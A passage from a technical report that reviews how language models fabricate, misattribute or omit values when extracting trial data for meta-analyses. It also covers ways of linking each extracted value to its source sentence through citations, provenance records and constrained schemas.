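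Long and colleagues also reason that hallucinations would be spread fairly evenly across questions, but they found that models and people had trouble with the same ones. In a comparison of five questions in 30 articles, agreement between two sets of human answers varied across questions in much the same way as agreement between the model and people (r = 0.99). However, fabrication should be more common where the article is vague or leaves information out, and people also tend to disagree there. The correlation is also based on only five questions, which the researchers chose to cover low, moderate and high agreement.

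Training could also let a model give the right value from memory without finding it in the article. In the study, GPT-5 agreed with the published answers more closely than other models did on some questions, and it could describe the published review when asked. The researchers concluded that it had probably seen the review in training and excluded GPT-5's results. All the researchers are named on a provisional patent application for the extraction method.

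The study shows that an extraction system with well-designed questions can make few detectable errors on descriptive fields, but it gives little evidence about whether a model would invent a bleed count.

### Abstaining when the information is absent

Most research on abstention tests models on questions they answer in prose. Usman cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets of unanswerable or underspecified questions, on which leading models abstained inconsistently. Prose tests may miss the effect of required fields on abstention. Audits of medical extraction include few items that the articles don't report, so a model can score high on accuracy even if it abstains poorly.

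*BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data on how batteries age, defines the extraction task precisely and in a way that also fits medical articles. For each field, the system either returns a value or abstains, and it gives a quotation, its source and a confidence score. A hallucination is a value entered where no source states one, which matches this report's definition of a fabricated value and excludes misattributed values. The system aims to fill as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among filled fields below a chosen limit.

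Suppose a schema has 100 fields and the article reports values for 80 of them. One system fills 70 fields and gets two wrong, an error rate of 2.9%. Another fills 90 and gets 14 wrong, an error rate of 15.6%. If the error limit is 5%, the first system is better, even though it leaves more fields blank. At least ten of the second system's values must be fabricated, because the article reports only 80. The number of filled fields is therefore a poor measure of success unless one also knows how many the article reports.

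The cautious system still left out at least ten reported values, and audits should count such omissions too. A separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), records an omission when the system fails to return a reported value and a hallucination when it fills in a field that should be blank.

Stricter checking can produce more omissions. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a system that extracts methods from published reviews and then checks its own answers. An inspection of 60 reviews found many cases in which the model extracted the right information and a later check deleted it. This mainly happened when the review did not state the information in one continuous passage. In a trial report, such a check might delete a correct daily dose because the amount and the frequency are in different sentences. However, many of the documents with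 mostly blank fields were corrections, supplements or registrations that contained no review methods, so the system was right to leave those fields blank. The models trained only on trials failed to leave such fields blank.

A blank can also result from a software failure. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), which extracted 53 fields from abstracts of case reports on sarcoma (a type of cancer), distinguishes these failures from values missing from the abstract. If the abstract doesn't mention a number, the system stores "unknown". If the model's answers fail the automatic checks three times, the system leaves the field out of the record and logs the failure. A reviewer can then rerun only the failed fields. Because the system reads only abstracts, the full article may still contain a value recorded as "unknown".

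## How a correct number gets attached to the wrong group, outcome or unit

A meta-analysis can use a number only if it comes with the right description: the population, group, outcome, time point, statistic and unit. In the invented blood-pressure trial, −8.0 is the mean change in systolic pressure at week 12, in mmHg, among the 100 people analysed in the drug group. If an extractor gets any of these details wrong, the table entry is false even though the number is real. Trial reports are full of numbers that differ in only one detail. Some of the alternatives below are new additions to the invented trial:

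| Detail | What the field asks for | Another true value in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Drug | −5.0 (control group) |
| Time point | Week 12 | −6.1 (week 6) |
| Outcome | Systolic pressure | −4.1 (diastolic pressure) |
| Population | Everyone analysed | −8.8 (only people who took every dose) |
| Statistic | Mean change | 1.2 (standard error of the change) |
| Unit | mmHg | −5.3 (per cent of the starting pressure) |

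Most of these numbers would look reasonable in the field where −8.0 belongs, and a search of the article would find all of them. Models can mix up numbers when a table loses its headings during PDF conversion, but they also do this when the headings are intact.

### Wrong time points, populations and roles

*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a value with the wrong time point. SELECT2, a trial of a procedure to remove clots from the brain's arteries after a large stroke, reported deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days. The review needed the 90-day deaths, which were 68 of 177 people in the treatment group and 71 of 171 in the comparison group. OpenHands CLI, a general-purpose agent program, entered the hospital deaths instead (42 of 178 and 44 of 174), and its final report labelled them 90-day mortality. The relative risk is 0.93 with either set of numbers, so the mistake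 would be hard to detect from the pooled relative risk. But the difference in risk between the groups shrinks from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

A model can also confuse an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, with a per-protocol analysis, which includes only those who followed the treatment plan. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a system that automates whole reviews, lists this error among the system's failures, along with reading the wrong table and picking the wrong primary endpoint.

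Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested three older models on 58 trials. One model gave the share of men in the whole trial (10%) instead of the share in the intervention group (5%). Similar errors can occur in descriptive fields. In *From archive to resource* (2026), on extraction from animal studies at the drug company Roche, a model read "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" and entered Mauritius as the animals' supplier.

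Misattribution is probably more common than fabrication, though few studies count it separately. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract data from 36 studies for a Japanese sepsis guideline. Their category of "incorrect data" covers values from the wrong population, outcome, time point, group or set of analysed patients. In the first session with the basic prompt, the models together made 415 errors: 298 omissions, 81 incorrect values, 19 fabricated values and 17 others. The 81 may include some copying mistakes as well as misattributions.

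Li and colleagues also found mostly omissions. Across all their models and prompts, they counted 19,470 missing fields, 2,296 incorrect values, 267 entries that were too vague and 163 wrong units. They label everything except the missing fields as "hallucinated", which they define as a value that the article does not contain or justify. The 10% for men was in the article, so their hallucination count includes misattributed values and is a poor measure of how often the models invented numbers.

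Asking a model to check a finished table may not reveal these errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped two columns and some rows in a table covering ten sources, putting wrong entries in 40 cells. The model marked all 40 as correctly extracted and cited page numbers for them.

### Testing single items against linked items

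*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It uses 52 papers from civil engineering, medicine, agriculture, environmental science and social science that report statistical associations, such as the correlation between a body measurement and an eye condition. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, had to extract single items, such as the country or the sample size, and then sets of linked items. The largest set combined the independent variable (the predictor), dependent variable (the outcome), statistical method, conditions and effect size.

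The models received either one paper at a time or all the papers from one field together. An output counted as correct only if every item in it matched the reference standard and it came from the right paper. These are the average F1 scores across the five fields:

| Task | GPT-5.2, one paper | GPT-5.2, all papers | Qwen3-VL, one paper | Qwen3-VL, all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study setting, single items | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
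| Study setting, linked items | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Variables and methods, single items | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Variables and methods, linked items | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| All tasks, including calculations | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Linking the items lowered the score in every column. For pairs of independent and dependent variables, the average F1 was 0.26. Adding the statistical method reduced it to 0.21, and adding the conditions and effect size reduced it to 0.00 for both models, whether they had one paper or many. Giving the models all the papers at once usually lowered the scores, especially for Qwen3-VL. Tan and D'Souza describe this drop as consistent across fields, but in their table GPT-5.2's overall score in agriculture rose from 0.23 to 0.27.

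They identify four patterns in the errors:

- **Swapped roles.** In the three tasks that asked for pairs of variables, 688 of 4,430 wrong outputs (15.5%) had the independent and dependent variables the wrong way round, even though headings or formulas in the papers made the roles clear. For a simple correlation, the swap leaves the number valid. For a regression coefficient it doesn't, and in a trial, swapping the drug and control groups reverses the effect.
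- **Values tied to the wrong analysis.** When the models read one paper at a time, 518 of 2,403 wrong outputs (21.6%) in the two fullest tasks had a correct pair of variables with a method, effect size or condition from elsewhere. This happened most often in papers that used the same variables in several analyses.
- **Losses in dense papers.** Average recall, the share of true results that the models found, was 0.45 in papers with one to five results and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more.
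- **Errors that grow in aggregation.** The models extracted sample sizes with an F1 of 0.66, but when asked how many papers had a sample size above 100, they were right only 20% of the time. One missing or wrong paper is enough to spoil a count or a mean.

The recall figures are hard to reconcile with the F1 score of 0.00 for the same task. With a recall of 0.32 or more, F1 can round to 0.00 only if fewer than one output in 300 was correct, and the reported number of wrong outputs is too small for that. The error analysis presumably used looser matching, so the 0.00 probably means that the models almost never satisfied the strictest rule, not that they never linked an effect size to the right variables.

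The study has other limits. One person made the reference standard, and nobody repeated any of it to measure agreement. The matching was strict, and the models had no tools for searching the text or running code. The paper reports about 20,000 tokens of combined text for each field, or about 2,000 per article. A normal full text is much longer, so either the figure is wrong or the models didn't receive the whole articles. Only nine of the papers are medical, and the study covers associations between variables, whereas most extraction for treatment reviews concerns trial groups.

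### Why other tests give higher scores

The same model can do much better on other tasks. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 fill in 48 named fields for each of eight studies of knee surgery. According to their table, it got 328 of the 384 fields (85%) fully right. But in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, GPT-5.2 matched the reference standard exactly in only 46.5% of cases, and the best of the four models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, did so in 56.4%. The choice of articles, fields and scoring rules matters a great deal, even when models extract single fields.

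These tests score each field separately, so they can't show whether the parts of a result belong together. Xie and colleagues tested this and reported much higher scores than Tan and D'Souza. They used 195 results from the trials in ten published reviews. For a yes-or-no outcome, a system had to get all four numbers right (events and participants in both groups). For a measurement, it had to get six right (the mean, standard deviation and sample size in both groups). Their own system, MetaRigor, returned 199 complete results, of which 170 were correct, for an F1 of 86%. Codex CLI, a general-purpose agent using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 85%, so MetaRigor's design can't explain most of the improvement over Tan and D'Souza's scores.

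A likelier explanation is that the two studies asked for different things. Xie and colleagues specified the comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. Tan and D'Souza asked for every association in a paper, so the models also had to identify where one analysis ended and the next began. A systematic review is usually closer to Xie and colleagues' task, because its protocol names the outcomes and time points in advance. When Xie and colleagues removed the instructions that defined each task, including a ban on using results from other groups or time points, MetaRigor's F1 fell to 82%.

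MetaRigor got 88.9% of individual numbers right and 87.2% of results completely right. If errors in a result's four numbers were independent, only 0.889⁴ = 62% of results would be completely right. The errors must therefore cluster, with most results either entirely right or largely missing or wrong. This happens when MetaRigor omits a result or chooses the wrong time point, which can make all four numbers wrong. Checking whether a row describes the right comparison and time point may thus be more useful to a reviewer than rechecking its digits one by one.

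When MetaRigor used GPT-6.1 Terra instead, it delivered only 144 complete results, of which 134 were correct. Precision, the share of delivered results that were correct, rose from 85% to 93%, but recall fell from 87% to 69%. Xie and colleagues don't break down the wrong results by cause, so the rate of misattribution is unknown. Some wrong results were probably answers to questions the articles didn't address, because only 195 of the 405 combinations of study and target that the systems had to consider had a reported result. The researchers also developed the winning system themselves.

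Ahuja and colleagues report 91.7% accuracy for EviSearch, whose column definitions specify the group, time point and unit. This supports the idea that a precise question helps. The score is again for separate cells, with half credit for partly correct ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores for complete results.

Linking values to the right groups remains difficult when the study design is complicated. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on extracting data from 90 papers about intercropping, or growing two crops together. For each result, a model had to match the mixed plot with two single-crop plots under comparable conditions. The best average score was 0.577 out of 1, on a measure that combines accuracy with completeness and gives some credit for near misses. Missing output files counted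 as omissions, so part of the shortfall comes from software failures.

Dividing extraction into stages didn't help overall, as a single prompt scored best for all six models. In a closer look at eight papers, a multi-agent system produced eight records for a paper that contained three, and 15 for one that contained two.

Lu and colleagues then used the extracted data to repeat the original meta-analysis, which tested whether crops use land better when their growing seasons overlap less. The regression slope was 0.290 with human-extracted data from the same papers. With data from the single prompt, the slope was positive for all six models and statistically significant for five, but it was generally too large. The errors didn't hide the direction of the effect here, but they made its size unreliable, and treatment reviews usually need the size.

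### A standard error entered as a standard deviation

Some misattributed values have the right group, outcome and time point but are the wrong statistic, such as a standard error recorded as a standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how much individual patients vary, while the standard error describes how precisely the trial estimates the mean. In the invented trial used earlier, entering the standard error of 1.2 in place of the standard deviation of 12 cuts the variance of the trial's result from 2.88 to 0.0288 and multiplies its weight by 100.

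In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which assumes that all the trials estimate the same effect, only the precision of the pooled estimate would be wrong if the other trials had found the same difference. But suppose the invented trial, with its difference of −3.0 mmHg, joins four trials that have the same true variance and each found −1.0:

| | Correct entry | Standard error entered as standard deviation |
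|---|---|---|
| Invented trial's share of the weight | 20% | 96% |
| Pooled difference (mmHg) | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.9 to 0.1 | −3.2 to −2.6 |

The correct interval includes zero, so the evidence is inconclusive, but the mistake makes the drug appear to have a large and precisely measured benefit. A random-effects model reduces the mistake's effect because it adds an estimate of the real variation between trials to every trial's variance. With the common DerSimonian–Laird method, the invented trial would get 62% of the weight and the pooled difference would be −2.2. The confidence interval, −3.3 to −1.1, would still wrongly exclude zero.

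The mistake has a different consequence when trials measure an outcome on different scales, because reviewers then divide each difference by the standard deviation to get a standardised effect. In the invented trial this is −3.0/12 = −0.25, which is small. Dividing by the standard error of 1.2 gives −2.5, which would be enormous for a blood-pressure drug. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a real case from strength-training research. Athletes in one study improved their squat from 123 to 148 kg. A meta-analysis divided this gain by the standard error of 1.7 kg and got an effect of 14.1 after a small correction. With the standard deviation of 7.7 kg, the effect is 3.1.

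People often make this mistake. The tutorial *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists it among the most common data entry errors. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, cites a review that found statistical errors in 45% of meta-analyses, most commonly this one. In the 2005 check of Cochrane reviews that Mathes and colleagues summarise, about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations such as this one. All the data-handling errors changed the pooled results, but the checkers reported that none changed a review's conclusions. The audits of language models discussed here don't count this mistake separately, so it is unclear whether models make it more or less often than people do.

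A standard error recorded as a standard deviation is fairly easy to spot once all the trials are in one table. If most trials of a blood-pressure drug have standard deviations of around 12 mmHg, an entry of 1.2 stands out. If multiplying it by the square root of the group size gives a typical standard deviation, the entry is probably a standard error. The reviewer can then look for the label in the article, which may be in a footnote or the methods section.

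### Doses, units and laboratory thresholds

A dose needs a unit and a basis. The basis specifies whether the amount is for one administration or a whole day, and whether it is a total or an amount per kilogram of body weight. The drug group in the invented trial took 5 mg twice daily, so entering 5 mg as the daily dose halves it. Recording 5 mg per kilogram as 5 mg in total is a much larger error, because the true dose for someone who weighs 70 kg would be 350 mg. A check for implausible values might catch this error, but it would probably miss the halved daily dose, which still looks normal.

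There is little direct evidence on how often models confuse doses in trial articles. Li and colleagues found 163 unit errors but did not count dose errors separately. *Use of text-mining methods to improve efficiency* describes the closest documented case of a misread frequency, which involved a rule-based program that converted written prescription instructions into daily amounts. The program read "every 4 hours" as six doses a day, which is arithmetically correct, but the reviewers thought it would overestimate how much people actually took. They changed the program to distinguish the interval between doses from the number of doses in a day.

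Language models also have trouble with doses in patient records. In *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity*, formatting errors and incomplete extraction were most likely for drug dosages. The model sometimes returned a drug's name without its dose, or wrote the same dose in different ways, such as "100mg once daily" and "100mg daily". These omissions and inconsistencies make it harder for a program to calculate a comparable daily amount, although they are not confusions between a single and a daily dose.

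Published examples of confused laboratory thresholds are even harder to find, but the risk is easy to see. A fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, a standard threshold for diagnosing diabetes, equals 126 mg/dL. If a model enters 7.0 in a mg/dL column, the value is too low by a factor of 18. A model can also extract the right number and unit but record the wrong purpose for the threshold. One trial might admit people with glucose above 7.0 mmol/L, aim to lower it below 6.0 and record an adverse event when it falls below 3.9. A field called "glucose threshold" could hold any of the three, so the table needs a separate field for each, with the unit and direction (above or below) recorded beside the number.

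## Ways of linking each value to its source sentence

ExaCT and RobotReviewer, two extraction programs that preceded language models, selected text from the article, so a reviewer always knew where it came from. ExaCT (Kiritchenko, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2010) looks for 21 details of a randomised trial, including its sample size, outcomes and drug doses. For each detail, a statistical classifier scores every sentence and keeps the best five. A simple rule then picks out the value. For the start of enrolment, the rule takes the first date in the sentence. This works because the classifier has already chosen a sentence that probably contains the right date. It would fail on a whole article, which contains many dates. If no sentence scores high enough, the program displays "not found".

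In a test on 50 trial reports, 66% of the 1,050 fields were fully correct and 28% were partly correct. In the other 6%, none of the five sentences was relevant. One of the developers judged the answers after seeing ExaCT's suggestions, which may have inflated the results. ExaCT also didn't link related values. For a trial of two drugs, it could list both doses and both schedules without pairing them, so the reviewer had to match them by reading the sentences.

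*RobotReviewer* (Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, 2015) describes a system that assesses a trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted its result. The system was trained on 12,808 trial PDFs, using passages that Cochrane reviewers had quoted to justify their own assessments. Experienced reviewers who did not know where the passages came from rated the best of its top three sentences highly relevant in 60.4% of cases, compared with 56.5% for passages people had chosen, a difference that could be due to chance. Its risk-of-bias judgements were less accurate than those in published reviews (71.0% against 78.3%). The selected sentences explain only part of each judgement, because the system calculates it from words throughout the article, with an additional role for those sentences.

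*Toward systematic review automation* notes that both programs deliberately offer more sentences than necessary so that a person can choose among them. A language model instead writes the value token by token, which lets it convert units, combine facts from different pages and fill fields that nobody has written a rule for. But the −8.0 it writes is not tied to any position in the article, even if the same characters appear there. Linking the value to its source requires an extra step, which can also go wrong.

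There are four main ways to add the link. For the drug group in the invented blood-pressure trial, they would produce something like this:

| Method | Output for the change in systolic pressure |
|---|---|
| Quotation beside the value | −8.0, with a sentence that the model has copied out |
| Numbered sentences | −8.0, with a pointer to sentence 212 |
| Selector | The passage containing −8.0, copied by a program |
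| Later search | −8.0, then a sentence that a second step has found |

### Writing a quotation beside the value

The simplest method is to ask the model for a quotation. The model receives the article and a schema that has an evidence field beside each value field. It enters each value and copies the supporting passage into the evidence field. EviSearch stores quotations with its values, and the anticoagulant system of Mortezaagha and colleagues also captures supporting sentences.

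A model asked to quote the source sentence for each value generates the quotation in the same way as the value, so it can paraphrase, leave out words, join two separate sentences or invent the whole passage. A program can catch most of these errors by searching for the quotation in the article. The search won't catch a genuine quotation about the control group that is given as the source for a drug group value.

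The order in which a model writes the value and the quotation may matter, because each token depends on the ones before it. A model that has already entered 0 bleeds is likely to choose a quotation that fits 0. If it writes the quotation first, it can base the value on that quotation, or enter "not reported" if it finds no suitable passage. This reasoning doesn't show how large the benefit would be on trial articles.

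### Citing numbered sentences

A model can't misquote a sentence if it gives only the sentence's number. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to split each document into sentences and put a number in front of each one. The model reads the numbered text and writes its answer as a series of statements, each followed by a sentence number or a range such as 212–213. Software then looks up the numbers and displays the original sentences.

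The displayed text is therefore always genuine, provided that the cited sentence number exists. But the model can still cite an irrelevant sentence, cite one that supports only half of the statement, or give no citation. It can also cite so much text that the reader has a lot to search. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences. A program that splits text at full stops may also treat an entire table as one sentence, so for extraction it would make sense to number the table cells as well and keep their headings with them.

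Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the citations on whether they fully supported each statement and whether each cited passage was relevant. GPT-4o itself had a combined F1 of 65.6, while LongCite-8B, a much smaller model that they had trained to cite, had 72.0. On questions about a single document in English or Chinese, the task closest to data extraction, the two were almost equal at 80.6 and 80.8. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

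Asking for citations also made some answers worse. GPT-4o's answer-quality score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite sentences as it wrote. LongCite-8B improved from 67.6 to 71.7, which suggests that the unfamiliar format caused the drop and that training can remove the problem. A reviewer who adds citations to an extraction prompt should check that the values haven't become less accurate.

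Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improved LongCite's citations by testing whether the model needed the cited text. They compared the probability of the same statement in two situations, one where the model saw only the cited sentences and one where it saw everything else:

```
reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only)
       − log p(statement | document without the cited sentences)
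```

Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.90 with only the cited sentence and 0.01 without it. The reward is ln(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. If the abstract repeats the result, removing the cited sentence from the results section might leave the probability at 0.90, and the reward would be zero even though the citation is correct. Trial articles often repeat their main results, so this test is better for choosing among citations than for rejecting one.

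Chuang and colleagues sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward came from the model itself, so the method needed no human labels. Choosing citations this way raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations and then sampling again raised it to 79.1.

### Copying passages and generating nothing

A selector works more like ExaCT. VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, takes a question, retrieves passages that may answer it and returns only text that appears in them. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied it to more than 100,000 papers on computational linguistics. Their selector is a small model with 150 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It reads the question and a passage together and estimates the probability that each token belongs to the evidence. A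 program keeps the tokens with probabilities above a cut-off and turns them into passages.

The small selector scored higher than any of the language models they tested, which had to find and return exact passages. The test compared the selected words with those that human annotators had chosen:

| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained selector | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
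| GLM-5, the best language model tested | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |

The small selector did better because it left out more irrelevant text. Of the 100 test passages, 53 contained no evidence. The small selector returned nothing for 60, while one version of Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35. But the small selector missed more than half of the relevant words, so it could cause many omissions in data extraction.

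The evidence for its lead is weak. The 100 passages came from only 20 questions, and Recski and colleagues annotated them without measuring how well the annotators agreed. For the main result, they used a cut-off of 0.2, which they report gave the best F1 on these same passages, so the result favours their model. None of the papers reported a medical trial.

The paper's title calls the answers "hallucination-free", but this is true only in the sense that the system doesn't write new text. It can still return the control group's result when someone asks about the drug group. The program also discards any selected passage shorter than ten characters, a setting designed for prose that can remove numerical results. For example, "−8.0 mmHg" has nine characters, so the program would discard it if the selector marked it alone.

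A person or another model still has to convert the selected passage into a table value, for example by turning "5 mg twice daily" into 10 mg a day. If a model does this, showing it only the passage and the field's definition is safest, because it then can't take a number from elsewhere in the article. It could still guess or misread the passage.

### Searching for support afterwards

The last method separates extraction from citation. One model fills in the table, and a second step takes each value and its field definition, searches the article and returns the passage that seems to support the value best. The second step can use an ordinary search engine, another language model or an adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model to give it a new skill. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an adapter that adds citations to finished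 answers. To compare it fairly with other models, the researchers had each model cite sources for the same answers.

This method can add links to tables that already exist, including those that people compiled. It can also flag a fabricated value when the search finds nothing. It typically fails by returning a passage that contains the right number in the wrong role. For example, a search for "100 participants in the drug group" could return a sentence about the 100 participants in the control group.

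It isn't clear whether citing during or after writing works better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four collections of questions and claims, mostly with the same small model. Human raters found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of outputs when citations were added after writing and 69% when they were added during it. They also found citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of outputs, respectively, which is far too often for a systematic review.

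Their automatic scores are harder to interpret. On a fact-checking collection, citation during writing scored 94% for correctness, which combines precision and recall, but 27% for coverage. The paper defines recall and coverage in nearly the same way, as the share of the correct citations that the system includes. If they were the same, correctness could be at most 43% when coverage is 27%. Either the two measures differ in a way the definitions don't explain, or one of the figures is wrong.

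### Whether the link shows what the model relied on

A citation can support a value without being the reason the model wrote it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to write it. If a model knows from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to agree, they call this post-rationalisation.

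A search run after the model has written the value can't establish what the model relied on, because it only looks for matching text. A link that the model gives while writing may reflect what it relied on, but this isn't guaranteed. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which its developer had trained to answer from supplied documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had classed as relevant but hadn't cited. These percentages cover only cases where the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

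In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with no planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about the actor. After they added four words of that answer to a passage about a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage, although the article about Ledger was still there.

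The citation followed the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements in two collections of questions about Wikipedia and 9.1% in a third. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as one in seven, but the three collections together give 12.9%, or about one in eight. The rate was 2.9% on a collection of other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers did no better, and one was slightly worse, so training a model to be accurate doesn't necessarily make its citations faithful.

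The control also showed that such tests can mislead. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another statement, it cited those passages somewhere in the new answer 79–90% of the time. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model cited, so the high rate with planted words does not by itself show severe post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues' test had no such control, but for passages that the model had not cited before, it is reasonable to assume a control rate of zero.

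Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explains the citations. The model may also have known the answers already, because the questions were general, whereas it is less likely to have memorised a standard error from a little-known trial. The tests show that unfaithful citations occur, but the measured rates shouldn't be applied to medical extraction.

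An auditor who follows every link mainly needs correct citations. If the table gives −8.0 and the linked sentence clearly reports −8.0 for the right group, outcome and time point, it doesn't matter whether the model took the number from that sentence or from the abstract. Human reviewers also sometimes find a result in one place and cite another.

Faithfulness matters more when the value is wrong. Suppose a model reads the wrong column and enters the week 6 result, −6.1, for week 12. A faithful link leads to the cell under "Week 6", where the mistake is obvious. A later search, which in effect looks for the text that best supports the value, might instead find the sentence "Pressure had fallen by 6.1 mmHg by week 6, and the reduction persisted at week 12". This doesn't say that the reduction was still 6.1, but a hurried auditor could accept it.

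Finding links only after extraction can also mislead an auditor who checks a sample. A model that remembers famous trials could do well on those and badly on obscure ones, and correct links found afterwards would hide the difference. An auditor can test for this by changing the number in a few cited sentences, and wherever else the article repeats it, then running the extraction again. If −8.0 has been changed to −9.0 throughout the article and the model still enters −8.0, it isn't relying on the article for that value.

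Some methods can measure which parts of a document a model relied on after it has written its answer. ContextCite, which Chuang and colleagues used for comparison, repeatedly removes random parts of the document and estimates which parts affect the probability of each statement. With 256 trials, it achieved a citation F1 of 68.9, close to LongCite-8B's 73.8 in the same comparison. Because it needs so many trials, it is more suitable for investigating disputed values than for filling a whole table.

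### A provenance record for one value

A link is useful only if it still works when someone opens the file years later. This is what a full record could look like for the invented trial:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field | Mean change in systolic pressure, drug group, week 12, everyone analysed |
| Value | −8.0 mmHg, stated directly |
| Document version | Final journal version, file checksum 7c1e…a94b |
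| Converted text | Converter 3.2, text checksum 02fd…61c8 |
| Page | 6, with the coordinates of the passage |
| Kind of source | Running text |
| Exact quotation | "At 12 weeks, the mean change in systolic pressure was −8.0 mmHg (SE 1.2) in the drug group" |
| Words before | "We analysed 100 people in each group." |
| Words after | "and −5.0 mmHg (SE 1.2) in the control group." |
| Character positions | 18,204 to 18,294 |
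| Model | Model name and version, prompt version 4, temperature 0 |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Human check | Not yet done |

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If the file changes, the code almost certainly changes too, so an auditor can tell whether the journal has replaced the article with a corrected version. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Babaiha and colleagues recommend recording such settings, along with the prompt, the model version and how the software divided the text. This could improve reproducibility, which Schmidt and colleagues found tended to be lower in studies using language models than in earlier work on automated extraction.

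The Web Annotation Data Model, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common format for the link. An annotation connects a body, here the value, to a target, here the article. A selector identifies the relevant part of the target. The TextQuoteSelector stores the exact quotation and the text before and after it. The TextPositionSelector stores the start and end positions, counting characters from zero and excluding the character at the end position. The 90-character quotation above starts at 18,204, so its end position is 18,294. A FragmentSelector can identify a page of a PDF or a rectangle in an image, which is useful for figures.

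Both text selectors are worth storing because they fail in different circumstances. If a new converter adds one character on page 1, every later position shifts, but a search for the quotation still works. If "5 mg twice daily" occurs four times in the article, the quotation alone is ambiguous, and the surrounding words or the position are needed to identify which occurrence the link refers to. If the two selectors point to different places, the software should mark the link as broken and send it to a person for repair.

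### Computed values and values from several sentences

A computed value needs a link for each input and a record of the calculation. Suppose the invented trial's article describes the dose in two places. The record for the daily dose could then be:

```
Value:        10 mg per day (computed)
Calculation:  5 mg × 2 doses per day
Input 1:      5 mg, page 3, "each tablet contained 5 mg of the drug"
Input 2:      2 doses per day, page 4, "one tablet every morning and evening"
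Assumption:   the dose did not change during the trial
```

The reader can check both inputs and repeat the multiplication. The assumption also needs checking, because many trials increase the dose after a few weeks. Ordinary software should do the calculation, so that the model only has to find the inputs.

The same approach works for the standard deviation of 12, which the article doesn't report. Its inputs are the standard error and the number of people analysed. If the extractor had instead used the 104 people randomised to the drug, the result would have been 12.2. The difference is small here, but a reader couldn't explain it without the inputs.

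In the W3C model, an annotation with several targets means that the value relates to each target separately. Listing both dose sentences as targets would therefore imply that each one alone supports 10 mg a day, which is false. It is clearer to annotate the 5 mg and the two doses a day separately and have the computed value refer to both annotations. For a value that needs several sentences but no arithmetic, such as a result whose time point is in the previous paragraph, the record can likewise store each part separately and note that they belong together.

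A value of "not reported" has no source sentence to quote, so the record can instead list what the system searched, including whether it had the tables, figures and supplementary files. If the system searched only the main article before recording bleeding as "not reported", a reviewer knows to check the supplement before accepting that value.

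## Schemas that restrict answers and require evidence

A provenance record is most useful if the model fills it in the same way for every value. A schema makes this more likely by setting out what the model may enter in each field. For bleeding in the invented blood-pressure trial, part of the schema could be:

```
bleeds_drug_group:  whole number (0 or more), or empty
bleeds_severity:    "minor", "major", "both" or "not reported"
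bleeds_evidence:    the exact sentence that reports the bleeds, or empty
Rule:               enter 0 only if the article states that nobody bled
```

The number type rules out entries such as "a few", and the closed list of severities keeps the wording the same across trials. Software can check both, but a reviewer has to use the evidence field to check whether the model followed the rule about zeros.

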